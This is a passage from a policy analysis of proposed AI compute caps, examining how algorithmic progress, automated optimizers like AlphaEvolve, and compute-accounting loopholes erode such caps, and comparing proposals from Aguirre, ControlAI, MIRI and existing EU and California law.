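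No developer had reached the training cap by March 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs of early 2025 used about 10²⁶ FLOP and that growth continued, developers would reach the cap in the second half of 2026. A cap adopted now would probably hold the largest companies close to their current training compute, though they rarely publish those figures.

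Aguirre roughly equates 10²⁰ FLOP/s with the output of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The limit applies to a whole system of connected networks, so copies of a model that work together share one limit.

His tier table applies the 10²⁷ limit to training, while his chapter applies it to all the computation behind any single output. Under the chapter's version, a small model run on one problem for a very long time could also reach the limit.

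### Faster chips and kernels

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 of the $2-an-hour chips from the earlier cost example takes 289 days and costs about $1.39 billion. If a kernel writer gets 10% more work out of each chip, the run takes 263 days and costs $1.26 billion. If chips then deliver 1.3 times more FLOP per dollar every year, the cost of the run falls to about $340 million after five years. More developers could then afford to train the largest permitted model, but none could lawfully train a larger one.

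The operating limit has a loophole. Aguirre suggests approximating a system's rate of computation by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. If regulators used the chips' theoretical peak speed, a company with better kernels would get 10% more work out of the same allowance. To close the loophole, regulators would have to measure the operations the chips actually perform.

The counting method matters for the training limit too, since a faster matrix-multiplication algorithm lowers an estimate based on the hardware's work but not one based on the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods already differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the 2% that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm could save is negligible by comparison. But a factor of 1.4 is a lot of slack for a hard limit, equal to nearly four months of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year.

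Better chips and kernels also make the cap harder to enforce. Aguirre proposes monitoring clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more. He says reaching that speed takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of the newer B200s, at a cost of around $5 million. As chips improve, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters, and Aguirre thinks they might eventually have to watch single chips.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

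If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a developer who stays at 10²⁷ FLOP for five years ends up with a model as good as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the original methods. To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators have to divide the cap by the same factor:

cap after t years = 10²⁷ ÷ (yearly gain)ᵗ.

| Years after adoption | Cap at 3-fold a year | Cap at 6-fold a year |
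|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

After five years at the slower rate, the cap is about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4. At the faster rate, it is less than half of the compute used to train GPT-3 and barely above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which a model starts to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A limit that low would affect far more than a few giant companies.

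Enforcement also gets much harder. In the example, 1,000 chips would need 79 years to complete 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about four months to complete 4.1 × 10²⁴ and under four days to complete 1.3 × 10²³. A group that broke the rules could therefore reach the originally forbidden capability with a cluster small enough to hide.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the cap would have to fall within five years to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one chip could complete in an hour. No regulator could enforce such a low cap, though it also seems unlikely that progress could stay that fast for that long.

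On present evidence, narrow optimizers would cause only a small part of this erosion. In the generous case worked out earlier, six kinds of optimizer cut the cost of training by 32%, partly by making each FLOP cheaper. They cut the number of FLOP needed by about 25%, which regulators could offset by lowering the cap once, to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would have to lower it again only if optimizers kept finding savings of that size.

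Aguirre accepts that the caps will become less effective. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says that if the most capable systems improve as quickly, a computation limit won't be useful for very long. He thinks computation could even become "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would have to regulate risks or capabilities directly. He still expects the caps to provide valuable time.

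His plan lets an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety, but it sets no timetable. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a stricter version, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and a conference at least once a year to review the threshold. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the effective compute available under the cap would triple between yearly reviews, or rise about 1.7-fold if reviews were every six months.

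Lowering the cap could outlaw older models that were legal when they were trained. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later the agency lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10²⁶. Because the cap proposed in Aguirre's chapter covers the computation behind every output, the company would have to switch the model off, even though older training methods left it weaker than models the new cap allows. A sensible rule would hold each model to the cap in force when it was trained.

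### The compute causal graph

How much of the cap an optimizer uses up depends on what regulators count. Aguirre proposes a very inclusive method in an appendix on compute accounting. For any output of an AI model, he defines a "compute causal graph", the set of all earlier computations that could have changed that output if their results had been different. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI system produced some of the input, the graph also includes that system's training, and so on. He proposes that regulators assume an earlier computation mattered unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

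A hyperparameter tuner belongs in the graph, since a different learning rate produces different weights. A kernel search probably does too, because new tile sizes change the order in which a chip adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, and small differences can grow during training. A chip-placement program probably does not, because a new layout makes the chip faster without changing its arithmetic.

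For most narrow optimizers, the answer hardly matters:

| What the developer used | Its training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10²⁷ cap |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | At most 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.00004% |
| A typical small optimizer (assumed) | 10²² | 0.001% |
| VeLO | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| An optimizer built on a model like GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| An optimizer built on a much larger LLM (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |

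A developer who used the optimizer in the last row would have only half the cap left for the new model. AlphaEvolve is an example, since Gemini proposed the kernel that helped train later versions of Gemini. On a strict reading, the earlier model's whole training run counts towards the later model's cap.

The method therefore limits a whole line of models in which each helps to design the next. Suppose a company trains three such models, using 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each run is below the cap, but the third model's total includes the computation of the first two. That total is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the third model would be illegal. This directly limits the feedback loop that Aguirre worries about, and it restricts LLM-based optimizers while barely restricting truly narrow ones.

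Erben and colleagues would count far less. They would include a computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. They would count the games that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself, since each move depended on the network's current state. Searching for a good move took over 500 times as much computation as training on it. But they would leave out computation used to produce data that developers could reuse for other models, and by the same logic they would leave out a search for kernels or learning rates. They would also excuse developers from tracking minor items in detail if these total less than 20% of the computation. On a run at Aguirre's cap, that allowance would cover the computation needed to train up to ten models the size of GPT-4.

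Their version is much easier to apply. Under Aguirre's version, a company would need to know which AI systems had influenced its code and data, including text from other people's chatbots that had been posted online. But a narrow count misses real sources of capability. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the small model, while Aguirre also counts the teacher's.

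### Human changes and discarded trials

Two exceptions weaken the causal graph. First, Aguirre stops tracing backwards wherever "a human has provided a significant change to the input". Some cut-off is necessary, because otherwise a chatbot's training compute would be counted in every idea from a researcher who had learned something from it. But Aguirre doesn't define "significant".

Suppose an LLM-based optimizer trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP discovers a better update rule. If engineers paste its code into their training program, the optimizer's compute counts toward the cap and uses up half of it. If they learn the idea from the code and write their own version, they can argue that this compute no longer counts, though the rule saves them just as much training compute. The Lion update rule fits on one line, so engineers can rewrite a rule like it in minutes. A kernel of several hundred lines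 is much harder to rewrite without losing its speed. The exception is therefore easiest to exploit for training algorithms, which are the discoveries that erode the cap.

Under the second exception, if a developer trains several models and discards most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones don't count toward the cap. Suppose a company makes 50 trial runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, a total of 5 × 10²⁶. The trials would take up half the cap if a Bayesian tuner used all the results to choose the final settings. But if an engineer looked at the results and picked the best model, the other 49 runs wouldn't count.

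The rule discourages unsupervised search and reasonably doesn't count every failed experiment toward a developer's cap, but a company could keep its automated tuner and pay someone to approve the tuner's choices. Regulators would then have to decide whether a person who almost always accepts a program's recommendations is exercising judgment. They could avoid the question by counting every trial whose result influenced the final model, whoever made the choice. That would rarely hurt ordinary tuning on small models. In the μP experiment on GPT-3, such tuning took 7% as much compute as the main run.

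### The debate over compute thresholds

Existing compute thresholds trigger extra scrutiny of a model but don't prohibit developers from building it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. Erben and colleagues defend this use of compute as the best proxy available, because regulators can estimate it before training starts and check it without learning a company's secrets.

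They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, the opposite of what the erosion table implies, because they want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which use more compute every year. They add that regulators have limited staff, and that society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous. A threshold meant to pick out the newest models should therefore rise over time, while one that enforces a ban on a fixed level of capability, such as Aguirre's, has to fall.

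Critics doubt that a single FLOP threshold can track capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same model and had extra training in reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The extra training likely took less than 10% more compute, which would have achieved almost nothing if used for ordinary training.

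This is a serious problem for a cap that regulators lower on a schedule. Epoch AI says periodic updates could be enough if ordinary training became more efficient, but not if developers keep finding new uses of compute with very different returns. A developer under a cap has a strong incentive to move its compute to whichever use gives the most capability, so the cap might have to fall faster than past averages suggest.

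Another objection is that training thresholds ignore what happens after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one, which required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, covers running a model. He suggests that a developer might match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by training a smaller one with 10²⁴ and letting it make many attempts or reason for longer. He concludes that training thresholds are a useful first screen but not enough by themselves. Aguirre's plan is less open to this objection because it also limits operation, but those limits are loose enough that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could still use almost 10²⁷ on a single answer.

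Some critics want to replace compute thresholds with tests of what models can do. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, prefers thresholds based on capability once the tests are good enough, and accepts compute thresholds until then. Relying on capability tests would be a problem for a ban, because developers can fully test a model only after training it, and by then it may already be dangerous or someone may have copied it.

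That is why Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still favours banning training runs above a compute threshold. He says this works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions, and he considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. He would lower the threshold as needed. He would also restrict research that makes general AI more efficient, because he doubts a threshold alone could restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI's draft agreement starts from much lower thresholds than Aguirre's (covered in "Rules aimed at the optimizers and at their use").

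A compute cap might be harder to get around if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by adding up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each of 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips.

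These figures leave out failed experiments and many of the later large-scale tests, so the actual compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. For innovations that need a significant amount of compute, the requirement is growing about 2.5 times a year. Barnett projects that a typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is only a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

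Gundlach and colleagues found gains that increase with the scale of training. If the cap stops the largest runs from growing, developers also stop getting those gains, so the cap may erode more slowly than 3-fold a year. But a narrow optimizer that searches with small models would have all the compute it needs.

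## Rules aimed at the optimizers and at their use

A compute cap does little to limit a search that runs on small models. A government that wants to close this gap therefore needs a rule about the search itself or about how people use its results. It could hold developers responsible for the systems their optimizers help build, ban the use of AI to improve AI, ban such research even when humans do it, or restrict access to the tools.

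To compare these options, suppose a small company writes an evolutionary search program like the one that found Lion. The search takes 10²² FLOP, most of it for training small test models. It finds a training algorithm, a few lines long, that lets large models reach the same loss with 20% fewer FLOP. (No automated search has yet found one this good for large language models.) On the $2-an-hour chips from the earlier cost examples, the search costs about $14,000, and the algorithm saves about $280 million on a training run that would otherwise take 10²⁷ FLOP. The company publishes the algorithm, and a laboratory uses it to train a prohibited general system, which does serious harm.

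### Aguirre's remark on self-improvement

Aguirre suggests forbidding AI that can "autonomously self-improve" only in a footnote, and he doesn't include the ban in his tiers or safe harbors. The search program wouldn't break such a ban, because it improves the training of a different system, and people at another organisation choose to use the result.

A wider definition would solve part of this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord counts building an entirely new AI system as recursive self-improvement, even if the gains soon taper off. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line with a similar scope, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). It would let AI work on improving itself or another system only if people explicitly approved the work and helped with it. That covers the search program if it counts as AI, but the company could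 comply by approving its own search. The criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear, according to the paper.

A ban on self-improvement can also miss a loop made of separate parts. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* considers restricting AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process involving people. One problem it lists is that two systems can each obey the restriction but break it when connected. AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training software are close to this, because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits and AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training. Engineers decide whether to install each kernel, so Google could say that nothing in the loop improves itself autonomously. A regulator would have to judge how much control those engineers really have.

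### Liability for a successor's harm

Aguirre's strict liability extends to harm done by "the model or its outputs/actions". The new algorithm is an output of the search program, so a lawyer for the victims might argue that the phrase covers the harm it does. But strict liability applies only to systems in the triple intersection, and the search program is narrow. The program also used far less compute than the safe harbor's limit.

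The victims would therefore have to prove that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm. Causation would be hard to prove because the laboratory could have trained the same system without the new algorithm by using 25% more compute, so the harm would probably have happened anyway. The victims would have a better case if the laboratory could barely afford the run, but they would need its accounts to show this.

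English law has similar limits, though they may loosen. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that a UK taskforce found several ways businesses could be liable for AI harms they never intended. One is failing to use reasonable skill and care, a standard the taskforce expects to evolve. If most optimizer sellers began checking who their customers were, a seller who didn't check might look negligent.

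A company that runs the optimizer and also trains the general system is strictly liable for that system, whatever tools it used. Google, for example, runs AlphaEvolve and trains Gemini. The gap in liability therefore mainly concerns independent toolmakers, and a small one couldn't pay for a catastrophe even if it lost in court. A legislature could extend strict liability to anyone who knowingly supplies an optimizer to a prohibited project. That would deter deliberate help, but it wouldn't cover a company that publishes its algorithm for everyone.

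### Safety cases that count indirect harm

If a regulator decides that a long unattended search is autonomous, the search program falls in RT-2. The company then needs a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Aguirre doesn't limit this harm to what the system does directly, so a regulator could ask how much the program's results would help someone build a prohibited system. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier because of its use, which supports that reading.

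This rule could be useful and require little new legislation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the company has to make its case before deployment, when it doesn't know what the search will find. Second, running the program in-house may not count as deployment, and publishing an algorithm the program found does not count as deploying the program.

Regulators could deal with both by reviewing results instead of programs. For example, a company might need permission to publish or sell any machine-made discovery that cuts the FLOP needed for training by more than 10%. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini would not need review, but the algorithm in the example would. Aguirre wants strong limits on the public release of powerful AI systems, comparable to those on the details of nuclear technology. Applying such limits to a few lines of mathematics would be a bigger step, because researchers routinely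 publish training algorithms and humans discover most of the good ones.

### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, goes further. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". This condition would bar AI from playing a major role in research or development that improves AI. A coding assistant could still correct typos or write trivial functions, but a language model could not optimize the parameters of its own successor. Aguirre endorses this plan as well as his own, though he thinks it would take even more political will.

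In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, a critic called this condition either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The line between a major role and a minor one is hard to draw. A programmer might reasonably call a short hyperparameter search a trivial function, yet it can decide how a large model trains. Programmers also often let an assistant write a whole function and then edit it, and it is hard to say when that help becomes major. AI companies would have a strong incentive to count as much as they could as minor. The critic also thought the condition stopped few dangers that the plan's other conditions didn't already cover, and preferred a plan that would burden developers less.

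One of the plan's creators replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that comes from mathematical optimization. It exempts AI and other software that people write by hand, so in the creator's view it affects only a small share of AI activity. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems, because gradient descent finds their weights. The exemption therefore covers ordinary software but does little for anyone who uses modern AI to write code.

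The definition also divides narrow optimizers in an odd way. The hand-written search program in the example contains no trained network, so it is probably not a found system, and the company could keep using it. AlphaChip has trained weights, so its owner could not use it to improve AI chips. But simulated annealing does the same job without training, and often did it as well in the San Diego tests. A company that had to give up AlphaChip might lose almost nothing by switching to it, in which case the ban would have achieved very little.

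Regulators could try to fix this by treating the new algorithm as the found system, since a search produced it. Then the laboratory couldn't use it to train anything. But a mathematician could work out why the algorithm succeeds and write a slightly different version, which would be human work.

### ControlAI's bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Alex Sobel introduced in Britain in September 2026, takes a different approach and would make it an offence to intentionally pursue automated AI research and development. ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer and describes it, in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, as a first step toward an international agreement. The bill covers AI systems that do a substantial part of this research with "material autonomy". Its list of activities includes the work of three kinds of optimizer from the earlier sections, namely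 training methods, the optimization of AI systems and their components, and the design of specialized AI hardware.

A system has material autonomy if it meets both of these conditions:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved these before each material stage.

The company's search program clearly meets the first condition, because it designed the algorithm. The second is harder to apply. Engineers chose the objective and the search method, but nobody could approve the design in advance, because the purpose of the search was to find it. A court might treat the entire search as one stage that the engineers approved, or treat each round as a new stage.

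Complying would take far more work under the strict reading, which requires a person to approve every candidate, than under the lenient one, which requires approval only for each round. An engineer could approve 20 rounds of a search in an afternoon. If approving each candidate took a minute, a search like AlphaEvolve's with 5,000 candidates would take 83 hours of someone's time. A search like FunSearch's with a million would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The strict reading would therefore rule out searches that make up for weak ideas with many attempts, while the lenient reading would let almost any search continue with occasional, minimal approval.

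The definitions are broad in other ways. ControlAI defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify in advance. This could include a Bayesian tuner, which isn't normally considered dangerous. The research offence covers work on any AI system, so it might also apply to a program that speeds up the training of an AI system that reads hospital scans. Ministers would have to specify the banned category in regulations, and could narrow it there.

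The penalties could include life in prison for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. ControlAI also proposes that courts order the destruction of algorithms and software tools made for developing superintelligence, including copies. By the time a court gave that order, the algorithm in the example would be on thousands of computers in other countries. A British laboratory might also be able to adopt an algorithm found abroad by automated search, because the research offence covers the automated work and not later use of its results. The laboratory would still break the law if it used the algorithm to build superintelligence.

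Parliament is unlikely to pass the bill. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government wouldn't support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

Import AI (2026) describes 23 milder proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for reducing the risks of automated AI research. They are meant to help governments move computing and talent towards running models and building applications, and to speed up research that makes automation safer. Shifting resources this way might reduce the number of searches for better training algorithms, but it wouldn't make any of them illegal.

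### MIRI's ban on the research

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning the research itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and sit on a council that governs the agreement. The coalition would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, each took about four or five times the upper limit to train.

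These thresholds alone wouldn't stop the search in the example. It uses 10²² FLOP in total, spread over many small training runs, so each run would be far below the level that needs approval. The resulting algorithm would then let a developer get as much from a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP as the old methods would from 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The research ban is meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A better training algorithm probably does both, since it raises what a legal run can achieve and lets a secret run succeed with fewer chips. The ban doesn't depend on whether the algorithm came from a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. Regulators therefore wouldn't have to decide whether the search program was AI or whether it was narrow, which is an advantage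 over the other proposals.

It is also why the ban would have such large drawbacks. People designed Muon and the other best update rules, and the ban could have stopped their work too. Scher and colleagues say they want narrow restrictions, but training algorithms are hard to restrict narrowly because the same algorithm can train many kinds of model. A researcher trying to make a medical model cheaper might discover something that also helped a prohibited one.

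The coalition would verify compliance partly by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring what people use them for. This works best on large projects, which need thousands of chips, but the search in the example needs only eight chips for about 36 days. If the search used an existing language model to write candidates, part of the work would also look like ordinary use of a permitted model. A reader of *A Narrow Path* similarly objected that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop people from improving algorithms.

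Scher and colleagues would therefore also interview researchers and use reports from whistleblowers. If 50 people in a laboratory work on forbidden algorithms, any of them might report it. Automated search weakens this safeguard because it can replace many of those people. One engineer with a search program and eight chips has no colleagues to report the project, and could describe it as an effort to train a small medical model more cheaply.

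Under the proposal, governments could respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. As a last resort, they could disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, creating some risk of authoritarian abuse and exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Anyone who thinks the race is less dangerous than they do will find the research ban much harder to justify, particularly if narrow optimizers contribute only a small share of algorithmic progress.

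### Export controls on chip-design software

Governments have more experience restricting tools. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department announced export controls on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a type used in the most advanced chips. In May 2025 it went much further, telling the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July, during trade negotiations.

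This is a useful precedent because three companies dominate the market, so a government can stop new sales by writing to a few suppliers instead of inspecting every customer. But the 2025 restrictions lasted only about five weeks, which is too short to show whether they slowed chip design. They also applied to customers in a particular country, whatever chips those customers designed, so they affected ordinary electronics as well as AI. The restrictions ended as part of a trade deal, and a country that relied on such controls to enforce a permanent ban would need to keep them out of trade negotiations.

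Controls on design software would not affect the company in the example, because a competent programmer can write an evolutionary search and no supplier can withhold it. Hosted optimizers are easier to control. Google could check AlphaEvolve's customers and refuse service to a prohibited project. But it may not see the tests its customers run, and anyone it turns away can download OpenEvolve.

Access controls are therefore most practical for chip placement and circuit design, where buyers depend on complex commercial products, but better placement does little to lower the cost of AI training. Access controls are least effective against improvements in training algorithms, which threaten a compute cap the most.

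### What existing laws cover

The European Union's AI Act does not close this loophole. Aguirre criticises it for restricting only the deployment of superintelligence in the EU, not its development. The Act's duties for powerful models apply to general-purpose models, which the company's search program is not. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though a commercial laboratory might not qualify. A language model inside an optimizer can still fall under the Act if its developer offers the model in the EU, as Google does with Gemini. The developer then has to assess the model's risks, but may still use it to improve training code.

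California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also doesn't cover the search program. It applies to developers who train general models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. That could make a laboratory disclose something about agents that do AI research in-house, but the law doesn't require permission for a narrow optimizer or for anything it discovers.

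### Which ordinary tools the rules would catch

The table compares how three of the proposed rules would apply to tools from earlier sections. The middle column assumes that nobody approves each stage of the work. The last column covers only the training thresholds, so MIRI's separate research ban could still apply.

| Tool | Found system under *A Narrow Path*? | Covered by ControlAI's research offence? | Could someone train it under MIRI's thresholds? |
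|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing for chip placement | No, people write it | Perhaps, if it counts as AI and the chip is for AI | It needs no training |
| AlphaChip | Yes | Probably, on an AI chip | Yes, without approval |
| Bayesian tuner | Probably not, though it fits a statistical model | Perhaps, if it counts as AI | Yes, without approval |
| TVM's autotuning compiler | Partly, because it trains its cost model | Perhaps, on AI code | Yes, without approval |
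| VeLO | Yes | Probably | No, it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| AlphaEvolve with a new LLM | Yes | Probably | Only with an LLM of 10²⁴ FLOP or less |

VeLO shows that a tool's training compute is a poor guide to the danger it poses. MIRI's thresholds would forbid training VeLO, although it did worse than hand-written update rules on large models. The same thresholds would let anyone run the much smaller search in the example, which found something far more valuable. *A Narrow Path* makes the same mistake because its rule applies to found systems, and VeLO is one but the search program probably isn't. ControlAI's bill could cover both, but it might also cover compilers and tuners that engineers use every day.

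A legislature could exempt a list of ordinary tools, but the list would be hard to draw up because a compiler that tries a hundred tile sizes and an agent that rewrites a kernel do the same job, and many products fall between them. Developers would also design new optimizers to fit the exemption. The size of the gain would be a better test, since a search that saves 20% matters more than a compiler that saves 1%, but nobody knows the gain until the search is over.

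### Who would pay for a broad ban

A hospital and a prohibited project may use the same chips, the same matrix-multiplication kernel and the same training algorithm. An inspector who found the kernel on a computer couldn't tell which of them it was for. Even its author might not know, because a general-purpose kernel works for any network with matrices of the right size.

A ban on making such optimizers would therefore affect everyone, and the published figures suggest it would do the most harm to users it wasn't meant to stop. Some of AlphaEvolve's customers reported far larger gains in training speed than Google got on Gemini, probably because their code had more room for improvement. A large laboratory could replace a banned optimizer with skilled engineers, but a small medical research group, whose work nobody wants to stop, often couldn't.

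It would be easier to apply the rule to large training runs, where the optimizers' results come together. Aguirre already proposes that companies register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could also require them to declare which algorithms and kernels they used, where these came from and how much compute these saved, and then lower the cap to match. Hospitals and small companies could go on using optimizers freely. In the example, the regulator would learn about the new algorithm as soon as an honest developer used it, and could cut a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to 8 × 10²⁶.

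A laboratory that trained in secret would not declare its work, so regulators would have to find it by its chips. This is possible while a prohibited system needs thousands of them. Each time better algorithms reduce that number, the rule covers less, and the pressure to restrict research on algorithms grows.
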